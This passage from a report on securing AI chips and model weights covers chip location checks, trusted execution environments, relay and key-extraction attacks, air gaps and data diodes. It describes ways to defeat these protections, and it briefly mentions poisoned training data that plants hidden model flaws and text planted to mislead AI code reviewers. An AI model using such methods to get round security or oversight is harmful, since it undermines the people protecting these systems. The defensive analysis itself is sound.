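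The check is harder to pass near the border of a restricted country. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. To rule out Kaliningrad, a chip in Gdańsk would need a round trip of less than a millisecond, which in practice requires a landmark in or near the city. In Western Europe or South America, a few landmarks could cover a whole region because the nearest restricted country is far away.

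### Physical limits and typical speeds

Internet traffic rarely travels in a straight line at full speed, so the fibre limit usually gives a circle much larger than necessary. Calibration can shrink the circle. The outline's preferred method is to plot the landmarks' distances against their delays and fit a curve that about 95% of the points fall below. The curve gives a likely maximum distance for each delay.

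Suppose calibration in some region shows that messages rarely cover more than 100 kilometres per millisecond. A round trip of 4 milliseconds then places the chip within 200 kilometres, half the previous radius. But this estimate is reliable only if the chip's messages travel no faster than that. A chip on a direct, uncongested private line could be 350 kilometres away and still respond within 4 milliseconds. IAPS judged that leasing such a line would not be a considerable challenge for a determined smuggler, and noted that the academic literature mostly relies on the assumption, often unstated, that nobody will do so.

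| Assumed speed | Maximum distance for a 4 ms round trip | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typical traffic (here 100 km per ms) | 200 km | A line faster than the usual routes |
| Light in glass fibre (200 km per ms) | 400 km | A radio or laser link |
| Light in a vacuum (300 km per ms) | 600 km | No known signal |

The vacuum limit is the safest but the least useful. From its own trials with real network times, IAPS estimated that under this limit, chips in permitted places might fail the check more than half of the time. For example, the Tokyo chip's circle grows from 933 to 1,400 kilometres at the vacuum speed and reaches into China. IAPS worked with the fibre limit because beating it would take a radio or laser route across most of the distance, and the equipment at each end would add delay. Verifiers could switch to the vacuum limit if anyone managed to beat the fibre limit.

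If a verifier combines several landmarks' readings into a best guess at the chip's position, an attacker can push that guess in a chosen direction by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delay moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another study, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the apparent position by about 700 kilometres. Delay can only increase the maximum distance calculated from each landmark, so the outline's claim that artificial delay cannot defeat the system is true of those maximum distances. A best guess needs extra protection, such as methods that tolerate some false readings.

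Accuracy depends heavily on the number of landmarks. IAPS put the accuracy of delay-based methods in general at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres. The outline cites a European test that was accurate to within 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks, and a similar result in the United States with 450. These tests measured machines whose owners were not trying to hide their location.

### CSET's comparison of methods

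In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published a more guarded assessment. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judged methods of locating chips by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It compared geolocation with physical inspections, inspections by video or mail, and inventory management software.

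Only physical inspections and delay checks, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Video, for example, falls short on security because an owner can stage a tour or fake the footage with AI, as Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later IAPS report.

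CSET then compared the two remaining methods on cost. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors, told Tavenner that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Inspections did not outperform delay checks on this measure in any scenario. The exact numbers depend on the team's assumptions about smugglers and detection, but the ranking is fairly robust because it held in every scenario. Delay checks also scale better, since a landmark can query thousands of chips, while an inspector has to travel to each site.

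CSET wants a small number of physical inspections alongside the delay checks, because when a check fails, someone has to go and find out whether the chip is missing or the network is slow.

CSET also recommends a centralised system, in which one body is responsible for knowing where every chip should be and checking that it is there, even after several changes of owner. A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor, a reseller and finally a user, and each sale is a chance to lose track of it. The responsible body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks. It would let companies choose their own methods during a testing period, after which BIS could require whichever worked best.

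In the study, CSET expects delay checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but argues that the method has significant shortcomings that limit its net value and that others have paid too little attention to them. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres. A delay check also cannot show who is using a chip, so a company in a restricted country could rent time on one that never leaves its approved building. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but nobody can know exactly how much.

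### What the landmarks would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, assuming several dozen landmarks at most. Each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though IAPS called these figures extremely tentative. At those prices, 50 landmarks would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years.

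Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later, much higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new landmark servers, at roughly $25,000 each. The estimate is higher because it includes more landmarks and because the yearly cost per landmark is nearly four times the top of the earlier range for running costs. Renting capacity from cloud providers could reduce the total.

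CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial", which fits the later IAPS estimate better than the earlier one. Servers are only part of the expense, because someone also has to maintain records of where chips belong, investigate failed checks and carry out inspections. Avellar reports that the US administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, so even 500 landmarks would take less than 3% of that budget. AI Frontiers describes one smuggling operation that moved $300 million worth of AI chips to Russia in six months.

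### From H100 prototypes to Fleet Intelligence

Developers have already built a rudimentary version of the check for Nvidia's H100 AI chip, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the prototype as successful. The demonstration used the chip's existing ability to prove its identity, and Transformer reports that it ran on ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud service. So a basic check needs neither new chips nor a new network of buildings. But the demonstration involved a cooperative owner, so it could not test how well the check would resist an owner who wants to cheat.

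In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that Nvidia confirmed it was working on location checks that time communication between chips and servers run by Nvidia. The current tool combines such timing with other data from the customer's servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

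On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and reported that it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company will also keep checking chips in person at customers' sites. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

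Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not give a starting date in its announcement, list the chips covered or say what would happen to a provider that refused. It also relays a report that the signed identity checks behind the tool work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That would exclude the older H100, the chip used in the prototype.

Fleet Intelligence also differs from the system CSET recommends. Nvidia runs the servers, and customers use the tool to account for their own chips. Nvidia profits from selling to those customers, a conflict of interest that an independent operator would avoid. The tool can still give auditors useful leads, for example if a provider registers 10,000 chips and 2,000 of them stop responding.

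### The dispute over feasibility

The semiconductor industry has opposed compulsory location checks. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade bodies wrote to Congress. As Transformer reports, they called the proposed tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association described such requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

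Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, disputes this. He co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review, published on 12 November 2026. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the safeguards ("yeah, of course we can do this"), though they never put it in writing. Foster has a stake in the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

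The technical evidence for feasibility is stronger than Foster's recollection. The H100 prototype worked, and Nvidia now plans to make a location tool compulsory for some of its customers. According to AI Frontiers, the chips already have the necessary hardware, and Nvidia would only need to update the firmware, the low-level software that controls them. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute and a former firmware engineer at Intel, told the publication that he did not think this would be much work. It is therefore hard to call a basic check "infeasible". The criticism that the system was "untested" was fairer, because no one has published a trial of a worldwide system against people trying to defeat it.

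Other critics doubt that a chip's location is worth knowing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China without any difference in location. Supporters can reply that they want to catch chips that have left Singapore, and that checking who rents the remaining ones is a separate task. CSET's warning about remote use accepts that location doesn't show who is using a chip, but is still compatible with using the check to find chips that have been moved.

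Nvidia has also worried that foreign customers will distrust chips that report on them, and may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The company insists that its chips contain no backdoors and no "kill switches" for disabling them remotely. A delay check requires neither, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would not reveal what a customer does with the chip or even exactly where the chip is. This answers the technical complaint, but customers may still object to a foreign government knowing which country their hardware is in.

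### Copies, storage and offline sites

The main limit of a delay check as a way to protect model weights is that it locates chips, not files. A chip can pass every check in an approved data centre while a stolen copy of the weights runs on other hardware abroad. That hardware may be of a different make, or may never have been enrolled in the scheme. Locating chips can help to protect weights only if another measure restricts the weights to those chips.

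The check also works only on chips that are switched on and connected. Avellar notes that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many are diverted into smuggling networks. The outline would require owners to report events such as resale or decommissioning, but smugglers have no reason to report honestly.

An offline data centre cannot reply to a landmark's timed messages. This affects the best-protected weights, because RAND's highest security level calls for a completely isolated network. A developer could open a narrow connection for the messages, but that would weaken the isolation. Inspectors could instead visit the site, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a register. Avellar considers such visits effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and recommends keeping them for high-risk exports and for chips whose delay checks gave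 odd results.

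## Releasing encrypted weights only to verified hardware in a known place

Encryption can restrict weights to particular chips, which a delay check cannot do. If a developer stores the weights only in encrypted form and releases the key only to approved machines, a copied file is useless anywhere else.

Methods for computing on data while it stays encrypted are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, an AI developer. Some machine therefore has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls that machine could try to read them.

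A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor, is meant to prevent this. Even the computer's operating system cannot read the TEE's memory, and the hardware disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch a program run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers with such features, and Nvidia built them into its H100 AI chip.

A TEE can also report what program it is running to a distant verifier, a process called remote attestation. When the program loads, the processor computes a measurement of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The processor signs the measurement with an attestation key tied to the hardware, and the manufacturer's certificates show that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

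A match shows only that a program with that fingerprint is running. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that a match does not show that the program behaves well. Someone has to inspect the program beforehand and confirm that it runs the model without copying the weights elsewhere.

### How a machine obtains the key

The developer encrypts the weights and can then keep the file in ordinary cloud storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe four steps for getting the key to an approved machine.

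1. Custody. A key server holds the key that decrypts the weights.
2. Connection. The program inside the TEE opens an encrypted channel to the key server. Other software on the machine carries the messages but cannot read them.
3. Attestation. The TEE sends its signed report, which includes a public key made for this exchange.
4. Release. The key server checks the report. If it passes, the server encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. Only the TEE holds the matching private key, so only the TEE can open the reply.

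The program then decrypts the weights inside the TEE's protected memory.

Under this arrangement, a thief can decrypt the weights without learning the key by changing the key server's rules about who may use it. An administrator who can edit those rules can therefore in effect decrypt the weights, so where the key server runs largely determines who has to be trusted.

| Location of the key server | Advantage | Main weakness |
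|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easiest to set up, sometimes with built-in checks of attestations | The provider, or a thief with an administrator's account, can change the rules |
| A machine the developer owns | The provider cannot change the rules | The developer has to build a secure server, and the key crosses an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

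Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third option. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. Developers must withdraw approval from retired programs, because the key server would otherwise still release the key to versions with known flaws.

Encryption doesn't protect the weights if even one backup is left unencrypted, and the weights are also readable during training unless training takes place in TEEs. A stolen encrypted file still has some value, because the thief can keep it and wait for the key to leak.

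The protection must also extend to the accelerators that do most of the arithmetic. The H100 can decrypt data inside its own protected memory. Designers can instead attach an ordinary accelerator to a processor's TEE, but the weights then travel between the two unencrypted. Large models run across many accelerators, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude the security of the links between accelerators from their analysis.

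### A genuine chip in an unknown building

Attestation identifies a genuine chip and the program on it, but not where the chip is or who can open the server that holds it. Puddu, in a doctoral thesis on trusted execution environments (TEEs), attributes this gap to how companies make and sell processors. Manufacturers can install certified keys at the factory, but they don't yet know who will own each chip. Even if every chip were individually identifiable, the verifier would still need to know which building each one was in.

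Suppose a developer wants to send its weights to a server in a guarded data centre. Malicious software on that server forwards the key server's request for a report to the attacker's own machine, which contains a genuine chip. That machine produces a valid report, and the software passes it back. The key server then releases the key to the attacker's machine. Researchers call this form of relay attack the cuckoo attack. Sethi, Peltonen and Aura (2019), in *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping*, credit Parno and colleagues with first pointing it out.

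A direct cable to the intended server does not help. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020) explain in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* that software on that server can still pass on whatever arrives through the cable. The chip that receives the relayed request follows the rules but cannot detect that the request came from somewhere else.

Puddu shows that the attack is harmful even though the second chip is also genuine and runs only the approved program. The attacker now has the machine holding the secret on their own premises, with unlimited time to try physical methods that a guarded data centre would prevent.

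If the key is in a TEE on the attacker's own machine, the attacker can also wait for researchers to discover a flaw in that type of TEE. If the key were on the intended server, that opportunity would end once the data centre's staff found and removed the malicious software.

### Timing the attesting device

Parno considered using the distance-bounding methods used for badges with an older type of security chip, but concluded that the chip signed its answers too slowly for a verifier to tell a local reply from a relayed one.

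De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues raised a similar objection to newer hardware, arguing that signing times still vary too much for protocols that tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds. *simTPM* (2019), which presents a design for mobile devices, also describes the cut-off time as hard to set, because many factors affect how quickly a device responds.

*ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) avoided the problem by timing a simpler operation than signing. A small trusted device plugs into the server, through a USB 3.0 port in the prototype. The device checks the attestation in the normal way and sets up an encrypted channel to the TEE. It then sends a random number, and the TEE adds one and returns the result. The device repeats this 50 times and accepts the server if at least 15 correct replies arrive within 186 microseconds.

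Puddu reports that local replies took 185 microseconds on average and relayed ones about 264. The simulated attacker had generous advantages, including instant computation and being only one network hop away. With these settings, a relay had a 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴ chance of passing, while a legitimate server would fail about once in 43 million checks. The device keeps testing the connection afterwards, and unplugging the device cuts the server off.

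These results largely resolve the objection about uneven signing times, at least for relays over a network. But the check relies on the delays that computers and network equipment add to a relayed message. It does not set a strict limit on distance, because light could travel almost 28 kilometres and back in 186 microseconds.

The second objection from De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues is harder to answer. ProximiTEE's trusted device has to remain intact while attached to an untrusted machine. The design assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the server, so the system needs a guarded room. The prototype also ran on Intel processors, and a version for weights would have to cover accelerators.

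Timing tests offer no protection against an attacker who has obtained a valid attestation key. The key lets software on the intended server imitate a TEE, and that software is physically close enough to pass any timing test. Dhar and colleagues proposed a separate defence, in which the server boots from the trusted device and stores a secret that an imitation would not have.

### Attestation keys extracted for under $1,000

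In 2025, several research groups showed that people with physical access to a server could extract its attestation keys. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed one of these attacks, *TEE.fail*, which affected recent Intel and AMD server processors. With the extracted keys, they could run work on an AI accelerator without any protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

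Intel (2025) responded that its products are still not designed to resist physical attacks of this type, and AMD takes the same position. Both companies had stated these limits before the attacks, which showed how little money it takes to carry them out.

A valid signature therefore no longer proves that a report came from intact hardware. Someone with an extracted key can sign a report describing an approved program that is not running. If a key server accepts any genuine chip of a certain type, its security depends on the least guarded chip of that type anywhere in the world.

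A key server is safer if it accepts only registered machines and refuses keys known to have leaked. Puddu warns that an attacker who controls a server while its owner registers it can substitute another machine's identifier. Staff therefore have reason to supervise registration and guard the servers afterward, since an hour alone with a registered machine could be enough for an attacker to compromise its key.

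### Proof of Cloud

Customers who rent servers cannot supervise them in person, so they need evidence from the provider. In *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues suggested that cloud providers publish lists of their processors' unique identifiers. A customer could then check whether the identifier in an attestation belonged to a known provider. This would be fairly easy to set up, but a list of processors does not show whether the server's other software is in an approved state.

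Proof of Cloud, which some of the same researchers presented in October 2025, adds evidence from a second chip, the trusted platform module (TPM) found in many servers. The TPM records the software that the server started with and signs that record. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. The design links a TPM's evidence to the attestation of a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a complete virtual computer.

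The verifier checks that both sets of evidence come from the same server. The provider's certificate identifies the physical server. The processor's report contains a fingerprint of a signing key tied to that server's TPM, and the key works only if the server started with approved software. The software measurements in the two reports must also match. If an attacker combines a report from one machine with TPM evidence from another, the verifier finds a mismatch.

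Rezabek and colleagues proved that the design resists relay attacks even if the attacker controls all the software on the server outside the TEE. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware, in the data centre or before it arrives, and that the provider issues certificates honestly. They argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from attacking its own servers.

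That argument is reasonable for a bank choosing a cloud company. It is weaker for the most valuable model weights, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit a single technician, who would not bear the provider's losses.

The measured delays are trivial for a machine about to load a terabyte of weights. In tests of 500 runs each, a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce its evidence, attestation on Google's cloud took 0.05 seconds, and comparing the records took 0.2 seconds. Rezabek and colleagues put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. Their slower figures, for a hardware TPM and a local test server, add up to nearly 2 seconds.

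Availability is a bigger obstacle. The design has two versions, one for virtual machines that the provider manages and a stronger one for customers who rent a whole server. Of the five cloud services that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google's fully supported both versions with Intel's TEE. The tests did not include AI accelerators.

The design indicates that a server is on a provider's premises, and often also gives its region and zone, which cloud providers commonly include in TPM certificates. Its accuracy depends on the provider's records of where each certified server is because, unlike a delay check, it does not measure location.

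### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for attaching conditions to encrypted weights. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that "WCM protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

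The exchange resembles the one that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. The machine asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, then sends back an attestation that ties the challenge to the running program and to a key for receiving the reply. The broker checks that the certificates and signatures are valid and unrevoked and that the attestation is fresh. It then releases the decryption key or refuses. The developer can withdraw access later if the agreed conditions change.

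OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Pogorelec concludes that passing the tests confirms the logic of the code, and that builders need to test separately on the hardware they plan to use.

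The standard does not solve the problem of extracted keys, because a broker cannot tell whether a signature came from an intact chip or was made with a stolen key. OPAQUE itself refers users to the research on physical attacks. None of the checks that Pogorelec describes measure where the hardware is.

### Dependence on guarded premises

RAND's two highest security levels call for trusted execution environments (TEEs) that are protected against physical attack. Intel and AMD exclude the most relevant physical attacks from their guarantees, so with current processors much of that protection has to come from the building's security. TEEs are most useful against people without physical access to the server, such as a remote intruder or a cloud administrator who controls only its software.

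A developer with its own data centre could take the provider's role in Proof of Cloud by certifying each server when it arrives. Rezabek and colleagues suggest something similar for private sites, with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records, and compare it to Apple's programme for checking its servers. Puddu describes an Intel scheme that lets organisations verify attestations themselves after an initial registration, so an isolated site would not need a permanent connection to the chip maker.

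Weights installed on a customer's premises are the hardest case to secure, because the customer owns the building, employs the guards and can spend months with the machine. Attestation can stop the customer's staff from copying the weights through ordinary software, but a customer willing to open the server could try to extract its keys. A developer that cannot accept that risk has to keep the weights in a building run by itself or a provider it trusts, and let the customer use the model remotely.

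## Air gaps and one-way data links

Guarding a building does little to protect the weights inside it if an intruder can reach them over a network. Cutting every connection to outside networks creates an air gap.

The US committee that sets rules for protecting national security systems defines the term more exactly in its glossary (CNSS, 2015). Two systems have an air gap between them if they "are not connected physically" and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. NIST's *Glossary* collects the committee's definitions alongside NIST's own, though NIST warns readers not to treat them as official.

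A firewalled network is connected to the outside by a cable, and the firewall checks each message on that cable against a list of rules and blocks any that break them. An attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall's software, or steals the login of the person who edits its rules, can then send data through the cable. An air-gapped network has no such cable, so the attacker needs a person to cross the gap or an object that a person will carry across it.

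The word "physically" leaves some doubt about radio links. In 2022, members of an industry group that sets rules for website security certificates discussed adding "or wirelessly" to the definition. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, worried that readers might then think turning off the wireless connection in software was enough. He expected that bridging a true air gap would always leave physical evidence, such as an unexpected cable or a switch in the wrong position. This test is useful because an intruder who controls a computer's software can turn its Wi-Fi back on but cannot plug in a cable.

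### How data crosses the gap

An AI developer cannot work in complete isolation, because training needs new data and researchers have to get their results out. The simplest way to move data across an air gap is to carry it on a disk. The definition of an air gap allows this, but anything hidden on the disk comes in too.

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 Standard therefore requires a staging area, a set of machines physically separate from the internal systems, where all outside data arrives first. Automated tools screen the data for malicious content. For an AI developer, this includes viruses, poisoned training data that can give a model a hidden flaw, and text planted in a code file that can mislead an AI system reviewing the code. Suspicious data stays in quarantine until people review it, item by item or by sampling. The developer also records which version of the screening tools checked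 which data, so that it can recheck old data when the tools improve.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A staging area can ensure that everything is examined before it enters, but some unsafe material may still get through.

Couriers are slow if a facility needs a steady flow of data, but a data diode can move the data by wire. NIST's *Data Diode* entry defines the device as one "that allows data to travel only in one direction". An optical diode, for example, has only a light source on the sending side and only a light detector on the receiving side, so an intruder cannot reverse the flow by changing a setting.

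Most network software relies on a reply confirming that each message has arrived, which a diode cannot carry back. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes products that combine one-way hardware with software to work around this limit. The software copies databases to the receiving side and imitates the servers that other programs connect to. The diode still cannot carry reports of missing data back to the sender, so designers have to build in some repetition or error correction.

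Strictly speaking, a diode ends the air gap, because it is a physical connection that works without a human courier. The risk this creates depends on the diode's direction. MITRE's *Directional Network Link* describes diodes in industrial plants that let staff view information from a safety system without being able to interfere with it. Those diodes send data outwards, which protects the system from tampering, but the same setup would give a thief a way to steal model weights. A diode that sends data inwards prevents theft over that link but can still admit malicious data.

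A model that answers questions from outside needs traffic in both directions. Designers can use two diodes, one for questions and one for answers, but the answer diode could also carry weights. This arrangement still sends all outbound data through one known point, where designers can inspect it or limit its volume.

### The SL5 Network and its Weight Enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues propose two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, where a company would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models. The network has no connection to outside networks, and the public cannot reach anything in it. It contains one or more Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them to train a model, run it or study its inner workings.

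This division lets researchers keep a fairly normal working environment. In the outer network, they can test code that humans have not fully reviewed, including experiments that AI models write and run on confined machines. In an enclave, every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs, and nobody may write and run code interactively.

Each enclave must stay within one facility. A company may have enclaves at several sites but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large to send at that rate, such as a full copy of the weights, has to travel on encrypted disks.

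Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves air-gapped, but they use the term more loosely than usual, because researchers in the outer network can send questions to a model in an enclave and deploy approved code there without anyone carrying a disk. An intruder who reached the outer network would have a narrow connection to the weights, so protection there depends heavily on the cap.

### Stretching an air gap between cities

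The SL5 Network can include several data centres and remote offices, so a researcher in a San Francisco office, for example, could use a model running in another state. The network still counts as air-gapped because the definition concerns the boundary between two systems, in this case the company's network and everyone else's. Links between the company's sites stay within one system as long as they never join an outside network. Every site, including a small office, has to meet the same physical rules, because an intruder at any of them would be inside the gap.

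The link crosses land that the company does not guard. If it passes through a telecom carrier's equipment, encryption separates it from outside traffic, and the term "air gap" applies more loosely. Nguyen (2026) describes a wider shift of this kind in *Air-Gapped*, a sponsored paper for the SANS security training institute. In newer designs, including classified cloud services, isolation is a goal that operators maintain through various controls rather than a fixed physical condition.

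To protect the links, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so an attacker who defeats the outer layer still finds encrypted data. If each device has a one in ten chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both do is one in a hundred. Using different suppliers makes independence more likely because they write their own firmware and manage keys differently. It would not help against a weakness in a cipher that both devices use.

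The draft leaves open whether long links can be made safe against the most capable states, even with several approved encryptors in series. This is partly because the encryptors must meet only Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether that is enough for their threat model. Government agencies and their contractors can obtain devices that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified to a higher standard. The draft also leaves open how to back up encryptors that stop all traffic when they fail.

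Distance also rules out some physical protection. Any enclave traffic that leaves a protected area, even if encrypted, must run through hardened conduit or alarmed lines. A company can install these between neighbouring buildings, but hardly across hundreds of kilometres.

If long links prove unsafe, large transfers between sites would have to go by disk. That would severely limit training across several data centres, because machines that train a model together normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could train separately and swap their updates once a day on physical media. They ask for evidence on the safety of long links and for ideas about how to train without them.

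### RAND's secure inference data centre

A facility that only runs finished models avoids many of these problems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which appeared in August, proposes such a facility at SL5. (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.)

The design divides the facility's systems into strictly separate parts. If they are well separated, an intruder who takes over the part that receives questions does not automatically reach the part that holds the weights. Data diodes allow data to flow in only one direction.

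RAND calls for formally verified protocols for exchanges between the parts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification in every case, not just the cases someone tested. These proofs are easier for small, simple components, which is one reason to include as few features as possible. RAND applies this principle from the overall concept down to the circuits. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, so it would not reveal that someone had altered a chip at the factory.

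Earlier in the year, Steve Comer of RAND and the security engineer William Young had presented a similar exercise in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026). The task was to secure an AI data centre against a state attacker. Comer and Young started from the losses they wanted to prevent, whereas security teams often start from a list of threats and add a control for each. The two then listed the steps the data centre had to perform and removed every step and feature it could do without, before deciding what constraints the remaining parts needed.

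The result is more like a single-product factory than a general-purpose data centre. It has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site. It operates intermittently, and its users must tolerate delays. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside".

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is the least obvious of these uses. If the facility worked as intermittently as the one Comer and Young describe, it could help with disaster planning but not with decisions needed within minutes.

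According to RAND, developers can build these facilities today with proven technologies. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024, and its view has changed at least partly because these facilities have a narrower task. The SL5 Standard, which also covers training and research, calls for security features that current commercial AI chips lack. Using proven components does not prove that the whole facility will work, however, and RAND recommends beginning detailed design and prototyping.

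### What each design lets through

| | SL5 Standard | RAND's inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside | Training, research and internal use of models | Running finished models |
| Software | Signed code in the enclaves, freer experiments in the outer network | Fixed |
| What comes in | Outside data that has passed screening in a staging area | Questions for the model, through limited connections |
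| What goes out | A capped flow from each enclave to the outer network, and encrypted disks between sites | Answers, through limited connections |

The SL5 Network has to accept many kinds of material because researchers constantly need new data and code. Its designers therefore put much of their effort into screening what enters and keeping experiments away from the weights. RAND's facility runs fixed software, so it has far less to screen. An attacker might still manipulate the model's answer with a malicious question, but would have few chances to introduce a new program.

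Changes are harder to make in RAND's facility. If researchers find a flaw in its software or want to replace the model, someone has to open a system whose security depends on its staying the same. The SL5 Standard provides for regular changes, but each one adds risk.

The SL5 Network serves only the company's own staff, and RAND's facility suits a few specialised users. If a company also sells public access to the same model from ordinary data centres, a thief can avoid the air gap by attacking those data centres.

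### Breaches on the public record

Attackers have crossed air gaps many times. The security company ESET (2021) examined all the publicly known sets of malicious software built to attack air-gapped networks and counted 17 over about 15 years. Four of them came to light in the first half of 2020. The groups behind such tools usually work for states or have their support.

All 17 sets of tools that ESET studied used USB drives to move data in and out of air-gapped networks. They include Stuxnet, the program best known for sabotaging uranium centrifuges in Iran. ESET found that all of them were designed for some form of espionage, and SecurityWeek reports that even Stuxnet collected information about engineering projects from the computers it infected.

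The record is probably incomplete. According to SecurityWeek, one of the tools, USBStealer, dates back to 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. The survey may therefore have missed many cases that were under way when it was published. It also covers only malicious software, so it would not include an employee who copied files onto a disk and walked out.

Even so, the pattern suggests that a facility should concentrate on its USB ports. ESET calls removing or disabling them on every machine the "ultimate protection". Where that is impractical, it recommends keeping ports only on machines that need them and cleaning each drive before anyone plugs it in. A weights facility could restrict transfers to a few supervised stations and remove the ports from all other machines.

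The SL5 Standard relies on disks for large transfers between enclaves, so it cannot eliminate removable media. A full copy of the weights would travel by the same general route that attackers have used to cross air gaps in every known case. Encryption protects a disk that is lost or stolen in transit, provided the key does not travel with it. The machines that write and read the disks need especially careful protection.

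### Emission leaks and shielding

Working computers give off radio waves, heat and sound, and their power use varies with what they are doing. Researchers have shown in laboratories that malicious software already on a computer can use these effects to send data out.

The published rates are low. In *PowerHammer* (2018), Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University reported that data could leak through power lines at 1,000 bits per second when measured close to the computer, and at 10 bits per second when measured at the building's electrical panel. *BitWhisper* (2015), by Guri and other colleagues, reported up to 8 bits per hour through heat between neighbouring computers. The transfer times below are size divided by rate.

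| Leak | Published rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power line, near the computer | 1,000 bits per second | 0.26 seconds | About 250 years |
| Power line, at the electrical panel | 10 bits per second | 26 seconds | About 25,000 years |
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | About 114 million years |

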